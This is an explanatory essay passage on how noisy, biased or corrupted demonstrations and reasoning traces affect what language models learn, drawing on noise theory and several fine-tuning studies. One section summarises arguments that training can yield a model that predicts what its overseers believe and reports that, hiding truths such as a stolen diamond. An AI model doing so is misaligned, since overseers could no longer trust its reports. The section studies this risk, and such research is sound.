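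**Malicious noise.** Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, study the worst case. An adversary replaces each example, with fixed probability β, with anything it chooses. The adversary knows the right rule and the learner's internal state and has unlimited computing power. It represents errors from sources such as an occasionally mistaken teacher or unreliable transmission equipment. Kearns and Li study the worst case because they want guarantees that hold whatever form the errors take.

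They prove that no learner can reliably get its error rate below ε once β reaches ε/(1 + ε), apart from trivial learning problems. For an error rate of 10%, that limit is 1/11, or about 9%. The proof constructs two worlds that produce identical data. Translated to the customs hall, they could look like this:

- **Red-scarf world:** 90% of smugglers carry heavy suitcases and 10% wear red scarves. Of the honest travellers, 90% carry backpacks and 10% wear blue scarves.
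- **Blue-scarf world:** the same, except that the smugglers wear the blue scarves and the honest travellers the red ones.

The official keeps one file on smugglers and another on honest travellers, and an adversary forges one record in 11. In the red-scarf world, the adversary adds blue scarves to the smugglers' file and red scarves to the honest travellers' file, and in the blue-scarf world does the reverse. In both worlds, the smugglers' file ends up with suitcases in 9 records out of 11, a red scarf in one and a blue scarf in one. The honest travellers' file doesn't distinguish the two worlds either. Whatever the official decides about scarves, the decision will be wrong for a tenth of the smugglers or a tenth of the honest travellers in at least one of the worlds.

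*Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* states the same limit, which holds for any number of examples. It also proves that if β is below the limit by Δ, the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to ε/Δ², up to logarithmic factors, so learning just below the limit takes many examples. According to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025), the noise rate in adversarial models is essentially a lower bound on the achievable error, whereas random noise below one half sets no such bound.

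Kearns and Li put an upper limit on the damage. If the malicious noise rate β is below ε/4, a rule that nearly minimises disagreements with a large enough sample will, with high probability, have an error rate below ε. Malicious noise of just under 2.5% therefore leads to an error rate of at most 10%. The no-carry tutor's mistakes are concentrated as an adversary's would be, even though the tutor doesn't mean to mislead anyone, so a 10% noise rate produces a 10% error rate.

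### When a biased tutor can be outvoted

A student trained on worked solutions learns a mistake as part of the task when the wrong answer is the most common one for some group of problems that the student can tell apart from the rest. It can still learn the right rule from biased solutions if the correct answer is the most common one in each such group.

Suppose a third tutor knows about carries but forgets to carry the one into the hundreds 30% of the time. For 251 × 13, this tutor answers 3,263 in 70% of attempts and 3,163 in 30%. A well-trained student using greedy decoding will always answer 3,263. If the tutor forgets 60% of the time instead, 3,163 becomes the more common answer, and the student always gives that. With 100 such problems in every 1,000, the tutor is then wrong on 6% of all problems and the student on 10%. Greedy decoding removes the less common answer whether it is right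 or wrong, so it can make a student better or worse than its tutor.

Random slips make it easier for a systematic mistake to produce the most common answer. If the tutor forgets the carry in 30% of attempts and makes assorted other mistakes in another 45%, only 25% of the answers are right. The assorted mistakes are spread over many different answers, so the most common answer is 3,163, the result of forgetting the carry.

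Whether a mistake is learned also depends on the student. Suppose the tutor who forgets to carry 30% of the time does so in 80% of attempts when the multiplier is 70 or more and in 5% otherwise, and that a third of the carry problems have such a multiplier. A student that treats all carry problems alike sees a 30% error rate and gets all of them right. A student that notices the difference learns to drop the carry whenever the multiplier is large. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) makes a similar point about training capable models on weaker models' labels, which is that the structure of the mistakes matters as well as their number, and has to be judged relative to the particular student.

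### An experiment with contradictory solutions

If these arguments are right, training should give no advantage to a correct rule over a false one that is equally frequent and consistent. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested this with small language models trained from scratch. The main training texts contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one.

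In one version, each wrong solution contained a random error, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In another, which Krestnikov calls coherent, the wrong solutions followed the same false rule for all problems of a type. For example, they might expand a(b + c) as ab + c.

Measuring which solution a model prefers turned out to be difficult. The usual method compares the probability of the correct solution with that of a single wrong one. Suppose random errors can take ten forms, and a model simply matches the frequencies in its training data. It gives 50% to the correct solution and 5% to each wrong one, so the correct solution wins every comparison even though the model has no preference for it. Krestnikov therefore added up every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced:

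aggregate share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all possible wrong solutions)

A model that only matches frequencies scores 50% on this measure, no matter how many forms the errors take. The table gives the main results, with model sizes in parameters (M for million, B for billion). The larger models used a newer architecture and were tested on problems that were not in their training data.

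| Wrong solutions in the training data | Model size | Aggregate share of the correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 86M | 59.0% |
| One false rule per problem type | 86M | 48.8% |
| Random errors | 418M to 3.08B | 54.5% to 56.8% |
| One false rule per problem type | 418M to 3.08B | 49.3% to 50.7% |
| False answer chosen by a visible digit | 418M to 3.08B | 43.1% to 44.7% |

The correct solution had a modest advantage over random errors and none over a consistent false rule. The 48.8% figure is slightly below one half because the false solutions were shorter, and shorter texts tend to get higher probabilities. Among solutions of equal length, it was 49.3%. With greedy decoding, the 86M models trained on random errors also solved more test problems than those trained on false rules, 52.8% compared with 35.5%.

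In the last row of the table, the false product was the true product plus one of ten offsets, chosen by the last digit of one number in the problem. The wrong answers varied, but a model could learn to predict them. When the choice depended on two or three digits, which made it harder to learn, the share rose to between 47.6% and 49.2%.

In the 474M model, the correct answer was still more likely than the false answer the rule selected, by about 65 to 35, and much of the remaining probability went to other wrong answers. No wrong answer had therefore become the most likely one. Krestnikov points out that the low share of 43% to 45% may reflect less confidence in the correct arithmetic rather than a shift toward the false rule, and the saved results aren't enough to tell which.

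A simpler test comes closer to that. When Krestnikov made the false rule more common than the correct one, the smallest models followed the majority. When 60% of solutions followed the false rule, these models favoured the false solution in 72% of comparisons. When 80% did, they favoured it in 90%. These are pairwise comparisons, but each problem had only one possible false solution, so the inflation problem doesn't arise.

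A separate set of arithmetic problems was an exception to the rule that consistent errors go unfiltered. The false solutions added the same constant to the first product every time and did the remaining steps correctly. The correct solution got a share of 55.6% at 86M parameters and 62.6% at 3.5M. Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this. The exception matters here because the no-carry tutor's solutions also have one bad step among good ones. But Krestnikov's models were trained on a correct solution for every false one, while the no-carry tutor never supplies a correct solution to a carry problem. A small preference for correct steps could decide the outcome when correct and false solutions are equally common, but it would probably not be enough when every demonstration makes the same mistake.

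The latest version of the paper also withdraws three claims from the first. In one, Krestnikov had argued that models filter out a false system more strongly when it takes more information to describe. Accuracy in pairwise comparisons had jumped from 47% to 79% when the wrong solutions followed two false rules picked at random instead of one. But the aggregate share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%, so the jump came from splitting the probability of a wrong answer between two answers. A second experiment for the same claim failed in a similar way.

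Another withdrawn claim was that the preference for correct solutions exists at every model size. Pairwise accuracy had suggested this, but on the main training texts the aggregate share was only 18.6% at 3.5M parameters and 44.1% at 26M. Part of the shortfall comes from the measure, because very small models assign some probability to wrong answers they have never seen. On a second set of texts, the preference appeared from 12M parameters. The last withdrawn claim was that training on consistent errors pushes the correct solution below chance, but that result was an effect of length.

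Even the largest of these models is small by current standards, and those above one billion parameters had only one or two training runs for most conditions, each covering less than half of the data. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models. For fine-tuning, it matters more that these models started with no knowledge of mathematics. The experiment is good evidence that the loss itself doesn't favour truth, but it doesn't show what happens when a model has already learned the right rule.

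### Predicting the overseer instead of the truth

A student that knows the right rule could still learn to give wrong answers, because it could learn to say what its overseer would say. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) develops this idea with an imaginary building that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the building and predicts what its security camera will show. People then train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using scenes they feel able to judge.

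The reporter could learn to answer in two ways. A "direct translator" puts the AI's own understanding of the scene into human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would conclude. If a thief has replaced the diamond with a convincing fake, the direct translator reports the theft and the human simulator says that the diamond is safe. The argument that training leads to the human simulator has five premises:

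1. The overseer's answers are the only target in training. The loss contains no separate term for the truth.
2. Some of these answers are systematically wrong.
3. The student is capable enough to work out both the true answer and the answer that the overseer would give.
4. Predicting the overseer therefore has a lower loss than telling the truth. The two strategies tie wherever the overseer is right, and only the prediction matches wherever the overseer is predictably wrong.
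5. If a capable student can carry out a strategy with a lower loss, training will find it.

Premise 4 is the earlier point about g, applied to a student that also knows f, but the consequences are worse. A student that has only picked up the no-carry rule makes that one mistake, while one that has learned to predict the tutor could also reproduce mistakes that never came up in training, if it can infer them from what it knows about people who never learned to carry.

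Christiano and colleagues point out that even if every mistake were removed, the two reporters would behave identically on the training data and have the same loss. Which reporter training produces would then depend on the inductive bias of the training process, meaning its tendency to find some solutions before others that fit equally well.

*Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (Cotra, 2022) makes a similar argument about reinforcement learning, where people reward a model's behaviour instead of supplying demonstrations to copy. When the evaluators are wrong and the model can work out the right answer, it gets more reward for giving the answer they believe. Cotra's example is a model trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s, which would get more reward for hiding a discovery that the Earth goes round the Sun. More thoughtful evaluators would correct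 some of these errors, but Cotra expects the model to adapt to whatever biases remain.

Premise 1 describes how the training works, and premise 2 is hard to deny for tasks that people can't check. Premise 3 becomes more plausible as models improve. Most of the disagreement is about premise 5, because real training is finite and starts from a model that has already learned a lot.

### Whether the truth is easier to learn

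However, the true rule may be easier to learn than the overseer's errors. Pretraining has already taught the student a lot about multiplication, so a few demonstrations may be enough to tell it that multiplication is the task. It would have to learn the tutor's peculiar mistakes in addition. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that translating what the model already understands is the most natural way to answer questions. They also argue that if training favoured the honest reporter when the data were perfect, it would still do so if the data contained a small enough number of mistakes.

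How much a mistake changes what the student learns depends on the kind of mistake, as a simplified calculation shows. The calculation treats the student as an ideal reasoner that initially considers it a million times more likely that the tutor multiplies correctly, with occasional slips, than that the tutor drops carries. It assumes the student expects slips in 1% of digits, spread evenly over the nine wrong ones. Each dropped carry then has a probability of about 1 in 900 under the "occasional slips" explanation and close to 1 under the "drops carries" explanation. After two dropped carries the odds are about even, and after a third they are more than 700 to 1 in favour of "drops carries". A set of 1,000 demonstrations contains about 100 dropped carries.

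Suppose instead that the tutor has 100 unrelated quirks, each as improbable at the start, and that each appears once. After one appearance, the odds still favour correct multiplication by about 1,100 to 1, so the student's prior knowledge would protect it well even though the tutor made the same number of mistakes. These numbers are only illustrative, and gradient descent, which adjusts the weights, doesn't follow ideal reasoning. But the reply probably works best against errors that are rare, varied and hard to describe, and worst against a simple bias that recurs throughout the data. An overseer's errors are also easier to predict if the student has already learned about them in pretraining, as it probably has for common human misconceptions.

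Cotra doubts that prior knowledge or inductive bias will be enough to keep a model honest when another strategy consistently gets more reward. She considers it "dangerous and brittle" to assume that training powerful enough to produce a transformative model will still settle on honesty in that situation. In *Appendices without specific countermeasures the easiest path to transformative AI*, she challenges those who disagree to pick an ability that a model has, describe training that seems to reward its use, and correctly predict that the model will do something else instead. For instance, a model rewarded for approaching red objects might approach purple ones because training produces that behavior more naturally. She expects such cases to be very hard to find.

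This challenge is strongest for long training on a powerful model, where even a small advantage in reward has time to take effect. It is weaker for short fine-tuning on a few thousand demonstrations. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also provides some evidence against it, since the strongest students imitated their overseers' mistakes less than smaller students did.

Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to increase the margin for error. One is to penalise an answer only when a person is confident that it is clearly worse than an alternative, so that an honest student is no longer penalised for failing to match arbitrary features of human answers. Another is to train an AI critic to point out how the person might be mistaken, and to leave out the cases where its objections create doubt. A third is to look for the few training examples that have an unusually large influence on the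 student, and then check or discard them. That could work for a handful of errors in a billion examples, but the no-carry tutor's 100 wrong solutions in 1,000 would hardly stand out as exceptions.

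## Which parts of a reasoning trace do the teaching

A noise rate is calculated by counting each solution as right or wrong, but a student trains on every token in it. A 400-token solution with an error in one digit may reach a wrong conclusion and still contain hundreds of correct targets, which are the tokens the student has to predict next. The harm from the error depends on where it occurs and whether later steps depend on it.

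### One solution, token by token

The no-carry tutor's solution to 251 × 13 takes three lines. If every digit, symbol and line end is one token, the student has to predict 36 tokens.

| Line | Targets | Digits that differ from a correct solution | Digits that are wrong given the tokens before them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 251 × 3 = 653 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 251 × 10 = 2510 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 653 + 2510 = 3163 | 14 | 2 | 0 |

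Only the 6 in the first line is a mistake. The other two digits that differ, both in the last line, follow validly from that 6, and a student that trains on them still practises copying and adding. Chandra and colleagues found that traces with wrong conclusions often contain reusable steps.

The dropped carry is a propagating error, meaning that later steps use it as input. If the tutor had written 653 in the first line but then added 753, the same wrong digit would have been a local slip, which later steps do not use. A student trained on the local slip has to predict a 7 at the start of the third line although the first line has a 6. It has to work out the 7 from the problem, whereas with the propagating error it can copy the digit from the first line.

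### Why counting tokens can understate the harm

Of the 36 targets, 35 are sound, but the targets don't all have the same influence. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the strength of each target's push on the student's raw score for that token as 1 − p, where p is the probability the student already assigns to it. Suppose the student assigns a probability of 0.98 to every sound target and 0.02 to the mistaken 6. The mistake then pushes 49 times as hard as any sound target and makes up about 85% of the loss on this solution. With the same probabilities, it would still make up about a third of the loss on a 400-token solution.

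Other demonstrations will largely undo that push if the mistake is random and reinforce it if the mistake is systematic.

Tokens also differ in how much they affect the answer. The same paper replaces single tokens and checks whether the answer is still right. Changing "calculate" to "determine" does no harm, and only a small fraction of tokens decide correctness. The 6 is one of them, so a student that has learned to drop the carry can write 35 sound tokens out of 36 and still get every such problem wrong. The standard loss ignores this difference. *VCORE* (2025), which proposes weighting tokens unequally, describes the usual average as treating every token as equally informative and reliable. It also explains that the average is the natural default because it gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient that training is meant to follow.

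Valid steps after a mistake can also teach bad habits. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (Misra, Vinod and Dai, 2026) gives an example in which the solver has to work out how many students are in a class. In the corrupted trace, 10.41722 students have brown eyes, and correct arithmetic from that figure leads to a class of 15.626 students. A model trained on this trace practises continuing after an absurd result as well as multiplication.

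### Slips that stay local and slips that spread

*Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data* (Havrilla and Iyer, 2024) was an early test of the difference between local slips and propagating errors. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-410m, a language model with 410 million parameters, on sets of 20,000 worked solutions. The tasks were the four arithmetic operations and finding the median of a list. A program solved each problem and printed the value of each variable as it changed, which let the researchers insert mistakes at any stage.

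For static noise, they let the program finish and then changed random digits in the trace or deleted random lines, which produced local slips. For dynamic noise, they changed the digits of a number while the program was still running, so the program continued with the altered number and the error propagated. They left the problem itself unchanged in both cases.

The student learned addition perfectly even when static noise corrupted 70% of the digits in every training trace, and failed only when it corrupted 90%. This matches the threshold for K possible labels, (K − 1)/K, which is 90% for ten digits. If a corrupted digit always becomes a different digit, then at 70% corruption the right digit appears with probability 0.30 and each wrong one with probability 0.08. At 90%, every digit has probability 0.10, so the data contain no information about which is right.

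The match depends on what "corrupted" means, though. Havrilla and Iyer write that digits are "randomly flipped", but don't specify whether a digit can be replaced by itself. If it can, then at 90% corruption the right digit still appears with probability 0.19, compared with 0.09 for each other digit. The student would then have failed because the signal was weak, and more data might have helped. Either way, the student must have used something close to greedy decoding.

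The student also kept its perfect score on addition when some traces had 90% of their digits corrupted and others were clean. This fits too, since even a modest share of clean traces makes the right digit much more common than any wrong one.

Students trained on answers without traces did much worse. Their accuracy in addition fell steadily to zero as the share of noisy examples rose. The theory would have predicted higher accuracy, because the right digits were still the most common. These students may have memorised the examples. In the noise-free comparison, Havrilla and Iyer gave them 100 passes through the data, compared with 10 for the students with traces. A student that sees only whole answers also has fewer repeated steps to learn from.

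Static noise hurt accuracy more where the trace left out intermediate work. In the median task, high noise lowered accuracy to about one half. Most failures were on lists of even length, where the student has to average the two middle numbers and the trace doesn't show how to halve their sum. Multiplication traces similarly give the results of additions without the steps.

Accuracy fell to 0.6 when 75% of the lines were missing from every addition trace, but was 0.91 when all of them were missing. The student seems to have learned better from examples with no method than from examples in which the method looked different each time.

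Dynamic noise was far more destructive. When the program altered more than half of the numbers it created, the student failed at every task. In the median task, the student could not reliably learn to halve a number when the noise rate was above 0.3. Havrilla and Iyer think that students cope with a local error by using several earlier steps, most of which are correct, but have no correct steps to use when an error propagates.

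This result limits how much we can expect averaging to correct random errors. Because the altered digits were random, the right next step should still be the most common one at a rate of one half, given unlimited data. But if a trace creates 20 numbers and the program has a one-half chance of altering each, only about one trace in a million reaches the end without an error. A set of 20,000 traces would then contain almost no examples of the last steps done with the right numbers. Dynamic noise also made some traces much longer, which may account for part of the damage. In practice, random mistakes can therefore be as harmful as systematic ones if they spread through most of the trace.

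Havrilla and Iyer also gave noisy examples to GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, in a prompt instead of in training. With six clean examples of the addition method, it got 92% of sums right. Its accuracy fell linearly to zero as the share of examples with corrupted digits rose, and even a little dynamic noise ruined its accuracy. With only six examples, mistakes have little chance to average out.

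### Randomised digits and shuffled steps

Pythia-410m is small, and its traces read like the output of a program. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a much more capable student, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on traces in ordinary language. The overseer was QwQ-32B-Preview, a model that reasons at length, backtracks and checks its work. They took 4,618 of its correct solutions to maths problems, altered them in various ways and trained a fresh copy of the student on each version. They also trained one copy on a similar number of solutions with wrong answers.

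The table gives the average score on four sets of competition and school problems. One set, from the AIME 2024 competition, has only 30 problems.

| Training data | Average score | AIME problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original student) | 54.2 | 5 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 | 12 |
| Traces with wrong answers | 63.1 | 9 |
| 50% of digits randomised | 64.2 | 11 |
| 70% of digits randomised | 62.0 | 9 |
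| 100% of digits randomised | 2.7 | 0 |
| Phrases such as "wait" removed | 63.0 | 10 |
| 33% of steps shuffled | 62.3 | 10 |
| 100% of steps shuffled | 56.1 | 7 |
| 100% of steps deleted, leaving the final write-up | 49.5 | 4 |
| 100% of steps replaced by steps from other traces | 44.5 | 3 |

Li and colleagues give the student's average score before training as 56.7, but its four scores average 54.2, a figure they also use elsewhere in the paper. Measured against 54.2, training on shuffled traces improved the student slightly instead of making it slightly worse, and training on traces with wrong answers produced about three quarters of the improvement that training on correct ones did.

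Small differences in this table mean little. One AIME problem changes the AIME score by 3.3 points and the average by 0.8. Three AIME problems account for 2.5 of the 3.2 points between correct traces and traces with wrong answers, and a second training run could easily change those three results. The drops from shuffling and replacing steps are more reliable, since they also appear on MATH500, which has 500 problems. The model scored 89.2 there with correct traces, 81.8 with shuffled steps and 77.0 with replaced ones.

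Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters and the content of individual steps hardly does, but their digit results suggest otherwise. They replaced a share of the digits with random ones from 0 to 9, which could match the originals. When they replaced 70%, the right digit still appeared with probability 0.37 (0.30 untouched plus 0.07 by chance) and each wrong digit with probability 0.07. When they replaced 100%, every digit had a probability of 0.10. The student coped as long as the right digit was the most likely one. When all digits were equally likely, it learned to write random digits and lost almost all of its previous ability.

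The content of the steps clearly mattered in that last case, but the student tolerated random errors in it. Li and colleagues did not try a consistent change, such as turning every 7 into a 1. The argument about systematic mistakes suggests that the student would have learned such a change.

Similar reasoning may explain why shuffling was so harmful. A fully shuffled trace usually opens with a step from the middle of the solution, and in these traces such steps often begin with a change of mind. Students trained on shuffled traces learned the most common opening in their data, and more than 92% of their responses began with a phrase like "Alternatively" or "Wait", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. When only a third of the steps were out of place, the proper next step was probably still the most common, and the average fell by just four points.

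Deleting the steps left a correct, fully explained solution, but training on it lowered the student's average. In another comparison, training on short solutions from a standard dataset lowered the MATH500 score from 84.8 to 70.4. Correct demonstrations can therefore be harmful, and a comparison between correct and incorrect traces has to keep their length and style the same.

A more recent experiment supports the finding on sparse errors. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) put noise into 5%, 10% or 20% of the reasoning steps used to train Qwen3-4B and found no clear loss of accuracy.

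### Errors like the ones that models make

Random digits are an artificial kind of mistake. Misra and colleagues instead studied the errors that a small model, OLMo-2-1B, made on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They sorted these errors into six types, including using the wrong operation, leaving out a step and using a number that was neither given nor calculated. A program then put one type of error into correct solutions and recalculated everything that followed. The researchers varied the type of error, its position and the share of solutions affected, and trained the model on 361 versions of the data.

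Accuracy, counted as getting a problem right in at least one of two attempts, fell steadily from 43.6% with clean data to an average of 13.8% when every solution contained an error. The drop in Li and colleagues' experiment was much smaller. The size of the student may be one reason for the difference. Another may be that the errors here were systematic. Each version of the data repeated a single type of error in the same position, either the first equation or the last. In one version, for example, the first plus sign always became a minus. The wrong solutions that Li and colleagues used came from a model's own failed attempts, which presumably went wrong in many different ways, and they were also much longer.

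The effect of error type fits this explanation. Accuracy fell most slowly when the error was an arbitrary number between 1 and 1,000, the most scattered of the six types. Accuracy still fell, however, and Misra and colleagues do not report the same advantage for their calculation errors, which they also drew at random.

An error in the first equation did more damage than one in the last, as one would expect of an error that spreads. The researchers also varied the steps and the final answer separately:

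- Wrong steps with the right final answer did the least damage.
- Wrong steps with a wrong final answer did more.
- Right steps with a wrong final answer did the most.

The last result, which seems strange if the model learns from the steps, probably has to do with grading. The scoring program checked only the final answer line, so a student that learned to finish sound work with a wrong number would score close to zero, even if its last equation was correct.

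*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) raises a related problem with studies that corrupt a chain of thought to see how the model's answer changes. Many chains end with a line such as "The answer is X", and models often copy that line instead of working from the steps. When the researchers removed only this line from GSM8K chains, a 3-billion-parameter model became nearly 20 times less sensitive to corruption near the end of the chain. Their tests, on models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, examined how models read a chain, not how they learn from one. Still, the results suggest that studies that corrupt traces should treat the answer line separately.

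Misra and colleagues then trained the model further with reinforcement learning, using correct reference answers to reward it. Accuracy recovered to about 60%, whatever share of the solutions had been corrupted. The model did even better, reaching 69.3%, when it had been fine-tuned on just eight three-line examples with nonsensical sums such as 655 + 115 = 26. Without any fine-tuning, it reached only 35%. They conclude that fine-tuning mainly teaches the form of a solution and that reinforcement learning teaches the reasoning. This is good evidence that a few examples can teach the format. But the recovery required a reliable way to check answers, which hard tasks often lack.

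### Correct conclusions after unrelated reasoning

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested the reverse case, in which the reasoning is wrong and the conclusion is right. The researchers trained models to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid, using demonstrations from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells to explore and always picks the one with the lowest total of distance travelled so far and estimated distance left. Each trace recorded every cell the algorithm added to the list or finished with, and the conclusion was the path. Because A* follows exact rules, a program could check every step a model wrote.

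Each model had about 380 million parameters and trained from random weights on 500,000 mazes. For some models, the researchers shuffled the search traces so that each maze came with a different maze's trace but kept its own correct path.

The training mazes were either Wilson mazes, which have no loops, or "Searchformer-style" mazes, which have walls in random places. The test mazes included a third, cave-like kind that neither group of models had trained on.

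| Training mazes | Traces | Correct paths, same kind of maze | Correct paths, cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | None | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Wilson | Correct | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Wilson | Swapped | 83.3% | 11.7% |
| Searchformer-style | Correct | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Searchformer-style | Swapped | 89.1% | 95.4% |

Training on swapped traces worked at least as well as training on correct ones, and in the Wilson mazes it worked far better than training without traces. The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace. A second run of the Searchformer-style models from different random weights gave a similar gap, with 64.9% for correct traces and 86.8% for swapped ones.

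Every path in the training data was correct, so the experiment doesn't show that a student can learn from wrong conclusions. In the swapped data, the trace gave no clue to the path, so a student could lower its loss on the path only by using the maze. In a smaller experiment with 50,000 mazes, swapping only some of the traces was worse than swapping none or all. With a mixture, a student can neither rely on the trace nor safely ignore it. Valmeekam and colleagues take the result as a sign that consistency matters more than meaning.

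It is less clear why unrelated traces are so much better than none. Valmeekam and colleagues speculate that the extra tokens may work as an addition to the prompt that makes the problem easier for the model, whether or not a person could make sense of them. Another possibility is that the traces taught the models something general about moving around a grid.

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, found a similar separation between correct traces and correct answers in small pretrained models that answered questions about a text. The correct training traces gave the type of question and the relevant fact. The incorrect ones gave a wrong type and an irrelevant fact but kept the right answer. One question was where a man had worked while also employed by Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. A model trained on incorrect traces quoted a fact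 about an air force college in 1959 and then correctly answered "History Museum of Armenia".

Overall, incorrect traces did not consistently lower accuracy, and correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of test problems. But the models may not need traces to answer these questions. On the dataset this example comes from, training on answers alone raised the accuracy of one of the two models from 6% to 60%.

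Traces that people find easier to follow are not necessarily better for training. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared four kinds of trace as training data. These were long traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, summaries of those traces, explanations written afterwards, and short program-generated traces that were correct by construction. The R1 traces produced the highest accuracy in three of the four models trained. The researchers then showed each type of trace to 25 people, who rated how easily they could follow each step on a five-point scale. The R1 traces scored 3.46 and the program's traces 4.84. Participants also rated the R1 traces as much more mentally demanding (4.65 compared with 2.31).

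An overseer who approves the traces that are easiest to read might therefore pick worse training data. The study doesn't isolate the effect of readability, though, because the R1 traces were also longer and came from a far more capable model.

### What small models can show about large ones

When researchers train a model from scratch on a formal task, they know exactly what is in its training data and can check its traces exactly. Such experiments can prove that something is possible, for instance that a model can reach the right conclusion after a meaningless trace. They are a poor guide to how often or how strongly this happens in a large pretrained model, which may already be able to do the task and has been trained on a lot of text in which conclusions follow from the steps before them.

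Even among small models, the maze result doesn't hold everywhere. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include two of the maze researchers, describes a similar test on generated school maths problems. The team trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on problems that needed up to 15 operations, and tested them on longer ones too. All the arithmetic is modulo 23, and a model that always answered zero would score about 15%.

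| Traces in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | Exactly 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% |
| Swapped with another problem's | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% |

Here swapped traces were slightly worse than no traces. Accuracy averaged 82%, but the models solved nearly all problems with up to four operations and only 30% of those with eleven. Apparently they could solve short problems without using the trace but needed a relevant trace for long ones.

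The scrambled traces fall in between. Their opening sentences were jumbles of tokens that no person could read, but they still contained the right names and numbers for the problem. Scrambling only the first 10% of sentences barely hurt performance, even on problems longer than any in training. So a trace can be invalid as an argument and still contain information that the model uses.

Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the maze experiment with a pretrained model, Qwen3-8B. The results match the earlier ones only partly, though the paper describes them as largely consistent. On Wilson mazes, the model found 99.7% of paths after training on paths alone, 100% with correct traces and 98.0% with swapped ones. On mazes with long corridors, which it had not trained on, the figures were 78.2%, 99.3% and 76.6%. Swapped traces did little harm but no longer helped, and correct traces had a clear advantage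 on the corridor mazes. On the cave-like mazes, the model did best with no traces at all. Valmeekam and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen3-8B may already have been trained on maze problems and needed only to learn the answer format.

Prior knowledge could also explain why Li and colleagues' student did so well despite wrong answers and noisy digits in its demonstrations. It solved 84.8% of the MATH500 problems before this training, so the demonstrations may mostly have taught it to reason at greater length and check its work. A student that had to learn arithmetic from the same traces would depend much more on the traces being correct.

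How much a pretrained model relies on its written steps also seems to vary with difficulty. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) altered a step in the middle of models' reasoning and examined more than 21,000 continuations. The model ignored the altered step in 45.3% of them, corrected the error in 26.9%, and carried it forward in 27.8%. Models carried errors forward more often on subjects they found hard, from 7.5% of the time in high-school psychology to 53.7% in a test of global facts. These models were answering questions, not learning from the altered steps. But if training works in a similar way, wrong steps will do the most harm on problems the student can't already solve without written steps.

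## Experiments with traces that all end in wrong answers

The careless tutor's failed solutions each contain about one slip in 15 operations, so the slips should still average out for a student trained only on those solutions. Every failed solution from the no-carry tutor contains a dropped carry, so a student trained only on those learns to drop carries. Training only on wrong-answer traces could therefore help or harm, depending on the mistakes.

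Li and colleagues' student model gained about three quarters as much from traces with wrong answers as from traces with correct ones. Four other studies looked more closely at wrong-answer traces, and all report that training on them can help. But the size of the benefit varies a lot, and other differences between the training sets could explain part of it.

### Comparisons with human solutions and right answers

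Chandra and colleagues took their traces from Gemma-2-27B-IT. They sampled 64 solutions to each training problem at a temperature of 0.8 and used a program to check whether each conclusion was correct. Where possible, they kept one wrong-answer trace and one right-answer trace for each problem. They then trained smaller models on the wrong-answer traces, the right-answer traces, or solutions written by people.

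The problems came from GSM8K, MATH (competition maths), MBPP (short Python programs) and Countdown, a game where the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. A wrong MBPP solution was a program that compiled but failed at least one test. The table gives the percentage of test problems that the 2-billion-parameter student, Gemma-2-2B, solved after each kind of training.

| Test | No training, four examples in the prompt | Human solutions | Wrong-answer traces | Right-answer traces |
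|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 25 | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| MATH | 17 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| MBPP | – | 22 | 26 | 29 |
| Countdown | 6 | – | 16 | 36 |

On GSM8K, wrong-answer traces were as good as right-answer ones and far better than human solutions. On Countdown, which has no human solutions, right-answer traces were more than twice as good as wrong-answer ones. The same contrast appeared in a larger student, Llama-3.1-8B, which solved 59% of GSM8K problems after training on wrong answers and 58% after training on right ones. On Countdown, it solved 21% after training on wrong answers and 38% after training on right ones. Chandra and colleagues conclude from the Countdown results that correctness matters when the traces come from the same overseer.

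Human solutions were a weak baseline in these experiments. On MATH, Gemma-2-2B did no better after training on them than it did with four examples in its prompt. On GSM8K, the overseer produced only 594 wrong-answer traces, so the researchers cut the other sets to the same size. The 29% therefore comes from training on 594 human solutions instead of the full 7,473.

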